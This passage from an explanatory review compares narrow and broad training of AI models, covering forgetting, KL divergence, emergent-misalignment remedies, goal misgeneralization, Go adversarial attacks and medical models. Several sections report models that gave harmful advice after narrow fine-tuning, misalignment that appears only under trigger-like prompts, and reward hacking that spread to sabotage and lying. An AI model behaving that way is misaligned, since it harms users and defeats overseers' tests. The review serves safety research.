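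Domingues's team also trained on each dataset only once, while Paramkusham trained much smaller models on his three times. Those smaller models may have had less robust safety training to begin with. An average change near zero can also result from individual models changing in opposite directions, as Nakao and Takemoto's did.

A medical developer therefore needs at least two kinds of test outside medicine. Asking for ordinary advice about unpaid rent may reveal whether the model now gives malicious advice to people who mean no harm. The developer also needs to test separately whether the model would help someone forge an eviction notice, because it might do so even if every answer in its training data was correct and kind.

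## The argument that training method matters more than narrowness

The third view of specialization relies on the possibility that developers can teach the same narrow skill with either a lot of damage to judgment outside its domain or almost none. If they can, narrowness alone can't be the cause. A developer who finds that a medical model's judgment has worsened outside medicine therefore need not give up on such a model, because another way of teaching the same medicine might have avoided the damage.

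*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of training the same models on the same narrow tasks. One task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. As in Huan's experiment with mathematics problems, one copy of each model imitated a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and another was trained by reinforcement learning. The team then measured the average change in performance on other tasks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and safety.

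| Model and method | Points gained on Countdown | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both copies of Llama were trained only on number puzzles, but only the supervised copy got worse at other tasks. Some of its 36-point loss probably came from a change in how it responds rather than from forgotten facts. In a test of ordinary conversation, its win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 percent to zero, which suggests that it had stopped giving usable replies.

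The contrast also appears when models are trained to follow a safety policy. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write answers without seeing the policy, then trained it to bring its word choices closer to those of a copy that had the policy in its prompt. The model's average score on general tests rose from 43.8 to 44.6, whereas training it to imitate ready-made safe answers lowered the score to 38.0. The first method also led to slightly fewer unsafe answers. But it used more carefully selected training prompts, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

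### Measuring how far a model has moved

The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Researchers measure the change with the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible answers,

KL(P, Q) = the sum over all answers of P(answer) × ln(P(answer) / Q(answer))

The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and the order of P and Q matters. KL(new, base) is large when the new model often gives answers that the base model rarely gave. KL(base, new) is large when the new model has almost stopped giving answers that the base model often gave.

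Suppose a base model has three possible answers to a question. A is wrong, while B and C are both right. A developer can remove the wrong answer by keeping the right ones in their original proportion, or by training the model to give only C:

| | Base model | Right answers kept in proportion | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B (right) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C (right) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
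| KL(new, base) | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

For the middle model, the calculation is 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.1) = 0.92. For the last, it is ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30. Both models are always right, but the last is two and a half times as far from the base model. The lowest possible value for a model that is always right is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, where 0.4 is the base model's chance of being right.

In the other direction, KL(base, new) is infinite for both models because neither ever gives A. If each keeps a 1 percent chance of every answer it dropped, the values become 2.09 and 3.25, so the models rank in the same order.

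On-policy training means training a model on answers it has just produced, as reinforcement learning usually does. Suppose B and C are both correct answers, and the base model produces B three times as often as C. On-policy training then reinforces B three times as often. In imitation training, the teacher supplies the answers, so if the teacher always writes C, the model has to learn C, even though B is also correct and the model already favored it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved in *RL's Razor* that, of all the fully correct models, an idealized form of reinforcement learning reaches the one with the lowest KL(new, base). Real neural networks satisfy the proof's assumptions only approximately.

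### Distance from the base model and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training. Among versions with equal scores on the new task, the reinforcement-trained ones kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while the supervised ones lost much more. The reinforcement learning included no penalty for drifting from the base model.

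To find out what predicts forgetting, the team used a much smaller network that had learned to classify pictures of clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. KL(base, new), measured only on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. KL(new, base) explained 93 percent, the size of the parameter changes at most 58 percent, and changes in the network's internal activity at most 55 percent. In the language models, KL(base, new) explained 71 percent. If the relationship is reliable, a developer can estimate the damage to old abilities without testing them, which is useful because nobody can list everything a general model can do.

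Forgetting depended on which answers the network learned from, and reinforcement itself doesn't seem to be essential. The small network forgot even less when it imitated labels calculated to keep it as close as possible to its starting point. A network that imitated a reinforcement-trained network's answers also forgot roughly as little as that network had.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base, new) and forgetting across their models and tasks. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge questions, imitating a larger model moved it further from the base model than imitating its own earlier answers did (48.4 versus 39.3), but it lost fewer points on other tasks (28.9 versus 34.6). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also suggests that KL is only part of the explanation. In a 3-billion-parameter model,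 reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

### How recent the model's own answers must be

Chen's team separately tested several differences between reinforcement learning and imitation. Removing the usual penalty on drift had little effect on forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement algorithm learned less but still forgot little. That left on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training, as the most likely reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

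The worked example suggests a shortcut, which is to sample answers from the base model once, keep the right ones and train the model to imitate them. Chen's team tried this, and the models still forgot a lot. One likely reason is that the team sampled only five answers per question. When answers run to several paragraphs, a question may have countless acceptable ones, so five samples represent the model's range poorly, and training on them repeatedly pushes the model towards those exact texts. The model also changes during training, so the old samples stop being typical of it.

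Models trained on fresh answers generated at the start of each pass through the data matched or beat the accuracy of those that had imitated a larger model, with mild forgetting or none. Generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with another pair of KL divergences, which compare the model with an ideal model for the task instead of with the base. Supervised training minimizes KL(ideal, model), which penalizes the model for missing any of the ideal's answers. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model, ideal), which penalizes it for giving answers the ideal would not. They simulated a model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training took probability from the old hump to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning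 moved the new hump to the target and left the old one almost intact. When they moved the target further away, the model trained with reinforcement learning began to forget as well.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar contrast, but its reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old behavior, while its supervised training uses only new data unless someone mixes in old examples. The result depends on the targets as well as the methods, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out about such comparisons.

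### When reinforcement learning forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier studies had used tasks that were too old or too similar to one another. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images on five recent tasks in succession: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Its average score on general tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with a standard form of reinforcement learning and to 44.9 with supervised training. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its six-point loss is not negligible.

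Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL(new, old), where "old" is the earlier model. Luo's team found that this penalty slowed learning without reliably protecting earlier skills, because it applies only to the current task. A medical model can stay close to its old answers about medicines while its answers about tenancy law drift. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

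B × √(H × KL(old, new) / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and the KL is the average per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can reach 1,000 tokens, a KL of 0.00002 limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.002 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The formula therefore shows what to control, but it promises little for long answers unless the drift is tiny.

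Developers often no longer have the old data. Luo's team instead discouraged changes to the parameters that had moved most during earlier tasks. The model's average general score rose to 64.3, above its starting score. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters did little to preserve performance on earlier tasks, so it matters which parameters a developer protects.

### What the remedies save and cost

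Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several remedies for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen models on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, then counted harmful answers to unrelated questions. They also counted harmful answers within the trained field to check whether the models had still learned from the data, because a remedy that prevents learning is of little use to a developer with good data.

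One remedy was to mix in general, harmless examples amounting to 5 percent of the training data. A refined version selected examples that misaligned models found much less probable than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. Another penalized the KL divergence between the new model and the original on the training data. A third, persona steering, added a pattern of internal activity associated with evil during training, so that the parameters had less need to learn it. The last was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behavior. These percentages are averages over the four datasets:

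| Remedy | Harmful answers elsewhere, 7B model | Harmful answers elsewhere, 32B model | Harmful answers in the trained field, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 35.7 |
| Random general data | 2.2 | 5.2 | 35.5 |
| Selected general data | 1.0 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 2.8 | 19.2 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 0.6 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 4.5 | 34.6 |

The KL penalty worked partly by keeping the model from learning what it was trained on. With the medical data, a weak penalty left 15.4 percent of answers outside medicine harmful and hardly affected answers within it. A penalty thirty times as strong eliminated harmful answers outside medicine, but also cut those within it from 51.7 to 6.6 percent. The penalty can also block harmless learning. When Kaczér's team taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, ordinary fine-tuning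 reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while the penalized model stayed at 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did not reduce performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, so its effect on learning seems to depend on how much a task conflicts with the model's existing behavior.

Persona steering was the most effective remedy for harmful answers, but it disrupted reinforcement learning. A small model that normally improved from 66 to 91 percent on school mathematics fell to 38 percent under strong steering. Mixing in general data didn't disrupt learning this way, though larger amounts of random data made the answers less coherent. Selecting the data prevented this loss of coherence but required first training some misaligned models to guide the selection. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, so small differences between remedies mean little.

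Mixing general examples into the training data can reduce damage, but it also makes the training less narrow, which complicates the argument that narrowness doesn't matter. On-policy training is better evidence that training method matters more than narrowness, because it can reduce damage without adding any other subject.

Low-rank updates are another common precaution. The developer trains two thin grids of numbers and adds their product to a full grid of parameters, instead of training the full grid directly. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, an update of rank 32 has 256,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million, which also saves memory. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a robot model learned a series of tasks with little forgetting, but only when the researchers combined low-rank updates with on-policy training and a large pretrained model. But low-rank updates do not prevent emergent misalignment.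 Kaczér's team used them in every row of the table, including the one with no remedy, and other researchers have caused the effect with updates of rank 1.

Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly edited the parameters of medical, legal and financial models, which strengthened their weakened refusals.

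### Inoculation prompting

A harmless example shows how inoculation prompting works. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picked up both habits. When the team put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

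Their explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The instruction has to describe the habit. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the broader misalignment, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention them did not. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also worked, even for the unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models still learned their narrow tasks. Betley's models may have stayed well-behaved when users had asked for insecure code to teach a class because the request acted as an inoculation.

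The method needs almost no extra resources to run, but it can be hard to choose an effective instruction in advance, and Anthropic reports that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. In the larger model that Kaczér's team tested, the method also interfered with what the training was meant to teach, reducing harmful answers in the trained field from 44.4 to 31.7 percent.

A more serious problem is that the model may still misbehave when given certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment with insecure code requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave them when the prompts resembled its training data. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind, with misalignment rates of 0.3 and 0.4 percent. Betley's reassuring comparison may therefore not extend to other models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned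 Neologisms* (2026) introduced the instruction earlier in training and found the same weakness. Every cue that resembled the instruction increased misalignment, although the same cues had no effect before the harmful fine-tuning. As with Betley's trigger words, ordinary tests could miss this, and a user might write a similar cue by chance.

### Small changes with bad content

KL divergence measures how much a model's answers have changed, not whether the change is good, so a smaller change can give a worse model. Suppose that, in the worked example, C is an honest computer program and B is a reward hack that an automatic checker also accepts. On-policy training then produces the reward hack 75 percent of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.92. Imitating C produces an honest program every time, with a KL divergence of 2.30.

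The harm may also spread beyond programming, as it did in Anthropic's work on reward hacking. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, strictly forbidding the cheating made the wider misconduct worse. Inoculation, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is allowed, can help here too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with penalties for detected cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model. The best remedies performed about as well as training in an environment where cheating was impossible, though penalties work only when the cheating is detected.

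Averages can also hide a complete reversal in how a model handles rare requests. Suppose one request in a thousand asks for help forging an eviction notice, and training changes the model from refusing 99 percent of these requests to complying with 99 percent. If nothing else changes, the average KL(new, base) is about 0.0045, roughly 1/200 of the value for the harmless change in the worked example. A developer who monitored only the average would probably miss the reversal.

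Limiting how much the parameters change may even favor general harm over harm confined to one field. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo's team, which found that a model needs smaller parameter changes to become harmful in general than to become harmful in one field only. The team also found that a KL penalty can suppress the general harm, but that it returns after a little further training without the penalty.

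Most of this evidence comes from small models. Shenfeld's team used reinforcement learning on language models with 3 billion parameters, and Chen's and Luo's teams went up to 8 billion. Kaczér's team reached 32 billion, but only for supervised training. Tan's team used GPT-4.1, but studied conduct rather than the link between KL and forgetting. Shenfeld's team says it is unknown how this link behaves in the largest models. They also repeated their supervised chemistry training on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These larger models started out more capable but, like the smallest one, lost earlier abilities in reaching the same gain in chemistry.

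## Whether broader training improves performance on unfamiliar tasks

Careful training can preserve a model's existing knowledge but can't supply knowledge it never had. Supporters of broad training expect variety to prepare a model even for cases that nobody thought to include. This benefit is hard to measure because broad datasets are usually also large, which makes it difficult to tell whether variety or size caused an improvement.

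### Separating variety from quantity

Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 questions about contracts, and another on the same questions plus 100,000 more from nine other fields of law. If the second model handles an unfamiliar immigration case better, the reason may be the variety of questions or the extra training. A fairer test would compare a model trained on 100,000 contract questions with one trained on 10,000 questions from each of ten fields, using the same amount of computation. Even then, the broader set is more likely to contain something close to the test case, so a better score may only mean that the case was less unfamiliar to the model trained on that set.

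OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, coped with unusual pictures, such as sketches of objects, much better than earlier models did. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested several explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They concluded that the diversity of the training images was the main cause, and that the captions and the size of the collection contributed little. But the web is full of sketches, so such pictures may not have been unfamiliar to CLIP. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained CLIP models on photographs alone, and much of the advantage on drawings and other renditions disappeared.

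*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) describes a more controlled test. Models learned to identify the color, shape, material and size of objects in simple scenes, and were then tested on combinations absent from the training data. Models trained on 216 colors instead of 8 were better at recognizing shapes in the new combinations. The gain remained large even when the 216-color training set was only a quarter of the size. The added colors apparently stopped the models from using color as a clue to shape.

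Training may need to reach a certain level of variety before it helps with unfamiliar tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained small networks to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. Each rule corresponded to a direction in space, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. The networks could handle rules pointing in nearly the opposite direction only when that angle was at least about 120 degrees, which covers at least two-thirds of all possible directions. Adding layers did not lower this threshold.

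### Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task

In reinforcement learning, an environment can be a program that sets problems and checks the answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments, including sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. They trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and kept the rest of the training the same. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so a model trained on only one did not run out of them. All four models did better on 50 unfamiliar environments when they had trained on more environments.

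This is close to a fair test of variety, but the 50 test environments came from the same suite as the training ones, and all of them consist of problems whose answers a program can check. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that a program can't check, such as whether a tenant should stop paying rent.

Zeng and colleagues also used tests from outside the suite. Training on all 400 environments raised one model's average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original training raised the score by only 0.5 points with over three times as much computation. But the original training was also broad, covering mathematics, coding, logic, science and following instructions, so this mainly compared new material with material the model had largely stopped learning from.

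He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at which kind of variety matters. They trained agents, models that take many steps and use tools, and increased one ingredient at a time. They then fitted the results to

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of the ingredient, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much of it they added. A larger α means a faster improvement. Each doubling of D removes a share of 1 − 2^(−α) from the part of the loss that the ingredient can reduce.

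| What increases | Example | α | Reducible loss removed by each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | A new problem report for the same software project | 0.07 | 5% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | Another try at a problem | 0.11 | 7% |
| Tasks | A different goal | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Structure | A different testing tool | 0.28 | 18% |
| Worlds | A different software project, app or website | 0.44 | 26% |

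The clearest comparison used 64 environments and the same amount of computation in both conditions. The agent succeeded on 18.0 percent of tasks in unfamiliar projects when all 64 environments were variants of a single software project, and on 26.1 percent when they were eight variants of each of eight projects. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments, so training on an enormous number of questions could still be effectively narrow.

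He and colleagues claim only the order of the values of α, and their models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters. They also estimate that acquiring a new world is the best use of money only if it costs less than about 40 dollars, and a software project with working tests may well cost more.

Other results are harder to interpret. According to *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, but the two sets differed in much more than variety. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that returns diminished as the number of tool-use environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller second gain is to be expected.

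Training on one narrow domain can also improve performance in others, which makes it harder to attribute gains on unfamiliar tasks to breadth. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on algorithmic problems, and its scores rose by 29.1 points in algebra and 22.3 in geometry. But when they trained a copy only on algebra, its score on visual pattern puzzles written out as text fell from 6.5 to 4.2 percent.

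### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also perform skillfully in an unfamiliar situation but do something its designers didn't want. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles, and earns a reward for collecting a coin at the far right.

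In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct throughout training, but running right had always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

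The training levels already varied greatly in layout and obstacles, so the agent learned to get through new ones. But it couldn't learn from that variety that the goal was the coin rather than the right-hand wall. Langosco and colleagues treat varied training as a precondition for this problem, because an agent trained on a few fixed levels tends to memorize its moves and fail to do anything useful in a new one. More variety could therefore make a system more dangerous if it improves the system's skills but leaves its goal ambiguous.

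A small amount of the right kind of variety in training helped a lot. When the team placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

In other games, agents needed more variation in training. Langosco's team trained an agent to find cheese in one corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had not established whether color or shape mattered.

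*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in mazes, scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training never finds the perfect agent, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, the agent may learn either goal. The wrong goal can survive whenever the share of levels where the two goals lead to different behavior is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. In the paper's experiments with ordinary random levels, that share had to reach about 10 percent in two maze games and about 1 percent in a third before agents learned the intended goal.

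The proposed remedy is to select training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. An agent that seeks the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, this worked even when only 1 percent of the levels in the original mix were informative. But the best possible score is often unknown. In a more complex game with keys and chests, a poor estimate of it made one version of the method do worse than random selection. The method also needs a reward that remains correct in the rare cases, which is hard to ensure when nobody thought about those cases.

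### Go programs and unusual play

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so it had little experience of positions that a strong player would never create. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo. This opponent was not good at Go in general, but it could steer the game towards a ring-shaped arrangement of stones that KataGo misjudged.

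From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions of this kind, and KataGo gradually became immune to the original opponent. The researchers then trained the opponent further and it began to win again, although each improvement in its win rate now took more computation. The developers kept adding such positions, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new opponent still beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91 percent of games, using an unrelated trick. That trick worked less well when KataGo had more time to search for moves, but a human expert could reproduce the attacks.

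In CoinRun, adding a small share of unusual levels to training removed most of the problem, partly because nobody was searching for further weaknesses. KataGo faced an opponent that kept searching for them, and training on examples of one weakness did not protect it against another.

The Go results weaken the argument that narrow systems are easy to test. Go has a small board, simple rules and a clear winner, yet KataGo still had serious weaknesses after millions of practice games. The results are weaker evidence for training across many subjects. KataGo's training lacked variety within Go, and a Go program also trained on law and chemistry would presumably have misjudged the same stones.

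### General and specialized medical models

If broad training helps a model both inside and outside a specialty, developers have less reason to specialize it. The comparison depends heavily on the models' size and age. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 models on difficult medical questions. Most came from a collection limited to questions that fewer than half of earlier systems had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets from that collection.

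| Model | Type | MedBullets | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | General | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion | Medical | 22.8 | 32.7 |
| Meditron3, 70 billion | Medical | 13.9 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | General, trained to reason | 24.0 | 33.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 70 billion | Medical, trained to reason | 30.3 | 50.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | General, trained to reason | 70.8 | 78.0 |

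MedGemma beat its own base model by more than 13 points on both sets, and the best openly available models of moderate size combined medical training with training in reasoning. Yet o3, a general model, was far ahead of all of them. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, so its lead could come from scale, better reasoning or broader knowledge. (Gemma's scores are below chance because the selection favored questions with tempting wrong answers.)

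The same pattern appears among small models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models scored about 17 and 20 percent higher, in relative terms, than the general models they were built from. But the best average of all came from Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning that is newer than those base models.

Specialization seems to help most with recalling facts. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of medical reviews that combine many studies. Automated judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's when the models worked from memory. Neither experts nor automated judges found a significant difference when the models received relevant source material. A hospital that can supply the right documents may therefore gain little from a specialized model on this kind of task.

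Some specialized models also do well. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* found that training 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text made them win about 3.5 times as often against a general 24-billion-parameter model. The specialized models were also wordier and sometimes mixed languages. For medical images, *MMBU* (2026) compared six medical models with their general counterparts. MedGemma and OctoMed did better than their counterparts in several areas of medicine, while the 32-billion-parameter Lingshu did worse in most.

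*Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that it was difficult to improve a finished general model's medical ability through further pretraining without losing some of its general ability. It suggests that training a model from scratch, or concentrating on the later stages of training, may work better. Including medicine in broad training from the start is a middle option between training a generalist and training a specialist.

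General models now also produce leading results in research mathematics, where specialized systems might have been expected to do better. This weakens the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that covering more tasks makes a system worse at each of them, at least for developers who can afford very large models. But breadth may not have caused the success, because developers also train these models heavily on mathematics, and nobody has published a comparison with an equally large model trained on mathematics alone. The results also reveal little about judgment, because the problems are precisely stated and the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on anyone's values.

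### Early breadth among world-class performers

In research on people, the very best performers often started out less specialized than their rivals. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, Science, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 international top performers. World-class adult athletes had practiced their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes had. On average, the world-class athletes had spent nine years of their youth on two other sports. Nobel laureates had more experience in other disciplines and professions than scientists who had won only national awards. The differences in breadth were 0.51 standard deviations in sport, 0.58 in science and 0.39 among opera composers.

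The pattern was reversed among young athletes, where the best had started their main sport earlier and practiced it more than weaker juniors. The groups of early stars and adult stars overlapped by only about 10 percent in both sport and chess.

One objection is that studying only top performers can create such a pattern even if breadth does no good. Suppose early specialization adds 2 points to everyone's adult performance, and that athletes need 8 points to reach national class and 10 to reach world class. There are 20 exceptional talents, who would score 10 without specializing, and 400 lesser ones, who would score 7. Half of each group specialize:

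| Result | Specialized early | Did not specialize early |
|---|---|---|
| World class | 10 | 10 |
| National class | 200 | 0 |
| Neither, so not in the study | 0 | 200 |

In this example specializing helped everyone, yet half of the world-class athletes trained broadly when young, compared with none of the national-class athletes. A researcher who studied only these two groups might conclude that breadth produces champions, because the data would leave out the 200 people whom breadth held back.

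Güllich and colleagues consider two related objections, that differences among top performers are too small to measure well and that extreme scores tend to become less extreme over time. They reply that neither can explain why the relationships reverse at the highest level. That is a reasonable answer to those objections, but the selection in the table does reverse the relationship. The example only works if a few people are far more talented than everyone else, which is plausible among Olympic champions. The review suggests that future studies match each top performer with a similar but less successful one, which would help if researchers could also match the pairs on talent.

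If early breadth does help, it may do so without improving thinking. Güllich's team offers three explanations. People who try several fields may find one that suits them better, they may avoid burnout and injury, or they may learn how to learn. Only the last involves transfer from one field to another, and Sala and colleagues found no such transfer on average, though they studied much milder training. Güllich's team also measured success only within each person's own field, so their review did not test whether champions who tried several fields when young have better judgment outside their own.

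The results also apply only to a tiny group of top performers. Among the general population and performers below the top level, more practice in a discipline is associated with better performance in it. Athletes who reach international junior championships are still about 49 times as likely as others to reach senior ones.

### When more variety doesn't help

Varied training data has drawbacks when a model has limited training time or capacity. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), language models learned invented facts from artificial text with different amounts of variety. With very little variety, the models made severe factual errors on unfamiliar text, and longer training usually didn't help. With a lot of variety, they learned the facts more slowly, even for familiar text. A developer with a small budget might do best with moderate variety.

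Broader training can also improve a system's average performance while making it worse in particular conditions. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested driving models trained under one, two or three sets of conditions. Training on two sets instead of one raised accuracy in an unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6 to 70.1 percent, but training on three instead of two lowered accuracy in another unfamiliar condition from 99.4 to 94.1 percent. For a car, a new weakness in a condition it used to handle well could matter more than a better average. Compared with single-subject training, mixing subjects similarly made Yang and colleagues' model better at logic but slightly worse at mathematics.

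Some material may be better left out of training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, even after extensive fine-tuning designed to teach it to them. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. This supports Drexler's idea that limiting a system's knowledge can make it safer, though the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

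Keeping some offensive material in training data may be more useful than removing it, if the model is corrected afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to a small model's pretraining data. Without correction, this broader data made the models produce more toxic text. But the models also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress. After correction, a model trained with a moderate share of 4chan text was less toxic than one trained on clean data and corrected in the same way.

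## Whether a specialist can recognize and keep to the limits of its competence

A specialist needs little judgment about unfamiliar cases if it can recognize them and pass them to someone else. If specialists can do this reliably, the argument for broad experience is much weaker, and proposals for domain-specific systems are more attractive. A specialist that can't do this will confidently answer questions about subjects it never learned.

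Recognizing that a question is outside its specialty and holding back from answering it are separate abilities for a model. A medical model might classify a question about rent as a legal one and answer it anyway. Or it might be set up to refer all legal questions elsewhere but misclassify this one as a question about asthma.

### People who claim to know invented terms

Psychologists can test whether people recognize the limits of their knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) studied overclaiming, which is claiming to know such things. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "annualized credit". The more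 people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

People claimed knowledge they could not have, specifically in the field where they felt expert. Those who thought they knew a lot about biology, for example, tended to say they recognized invented biological terms. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between feeling expert and claiming false knowledge, so they were probably not just trying to impress the researchers. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made some people feel more knowledgeable, and they were then more likely than others to claim familiarity with places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

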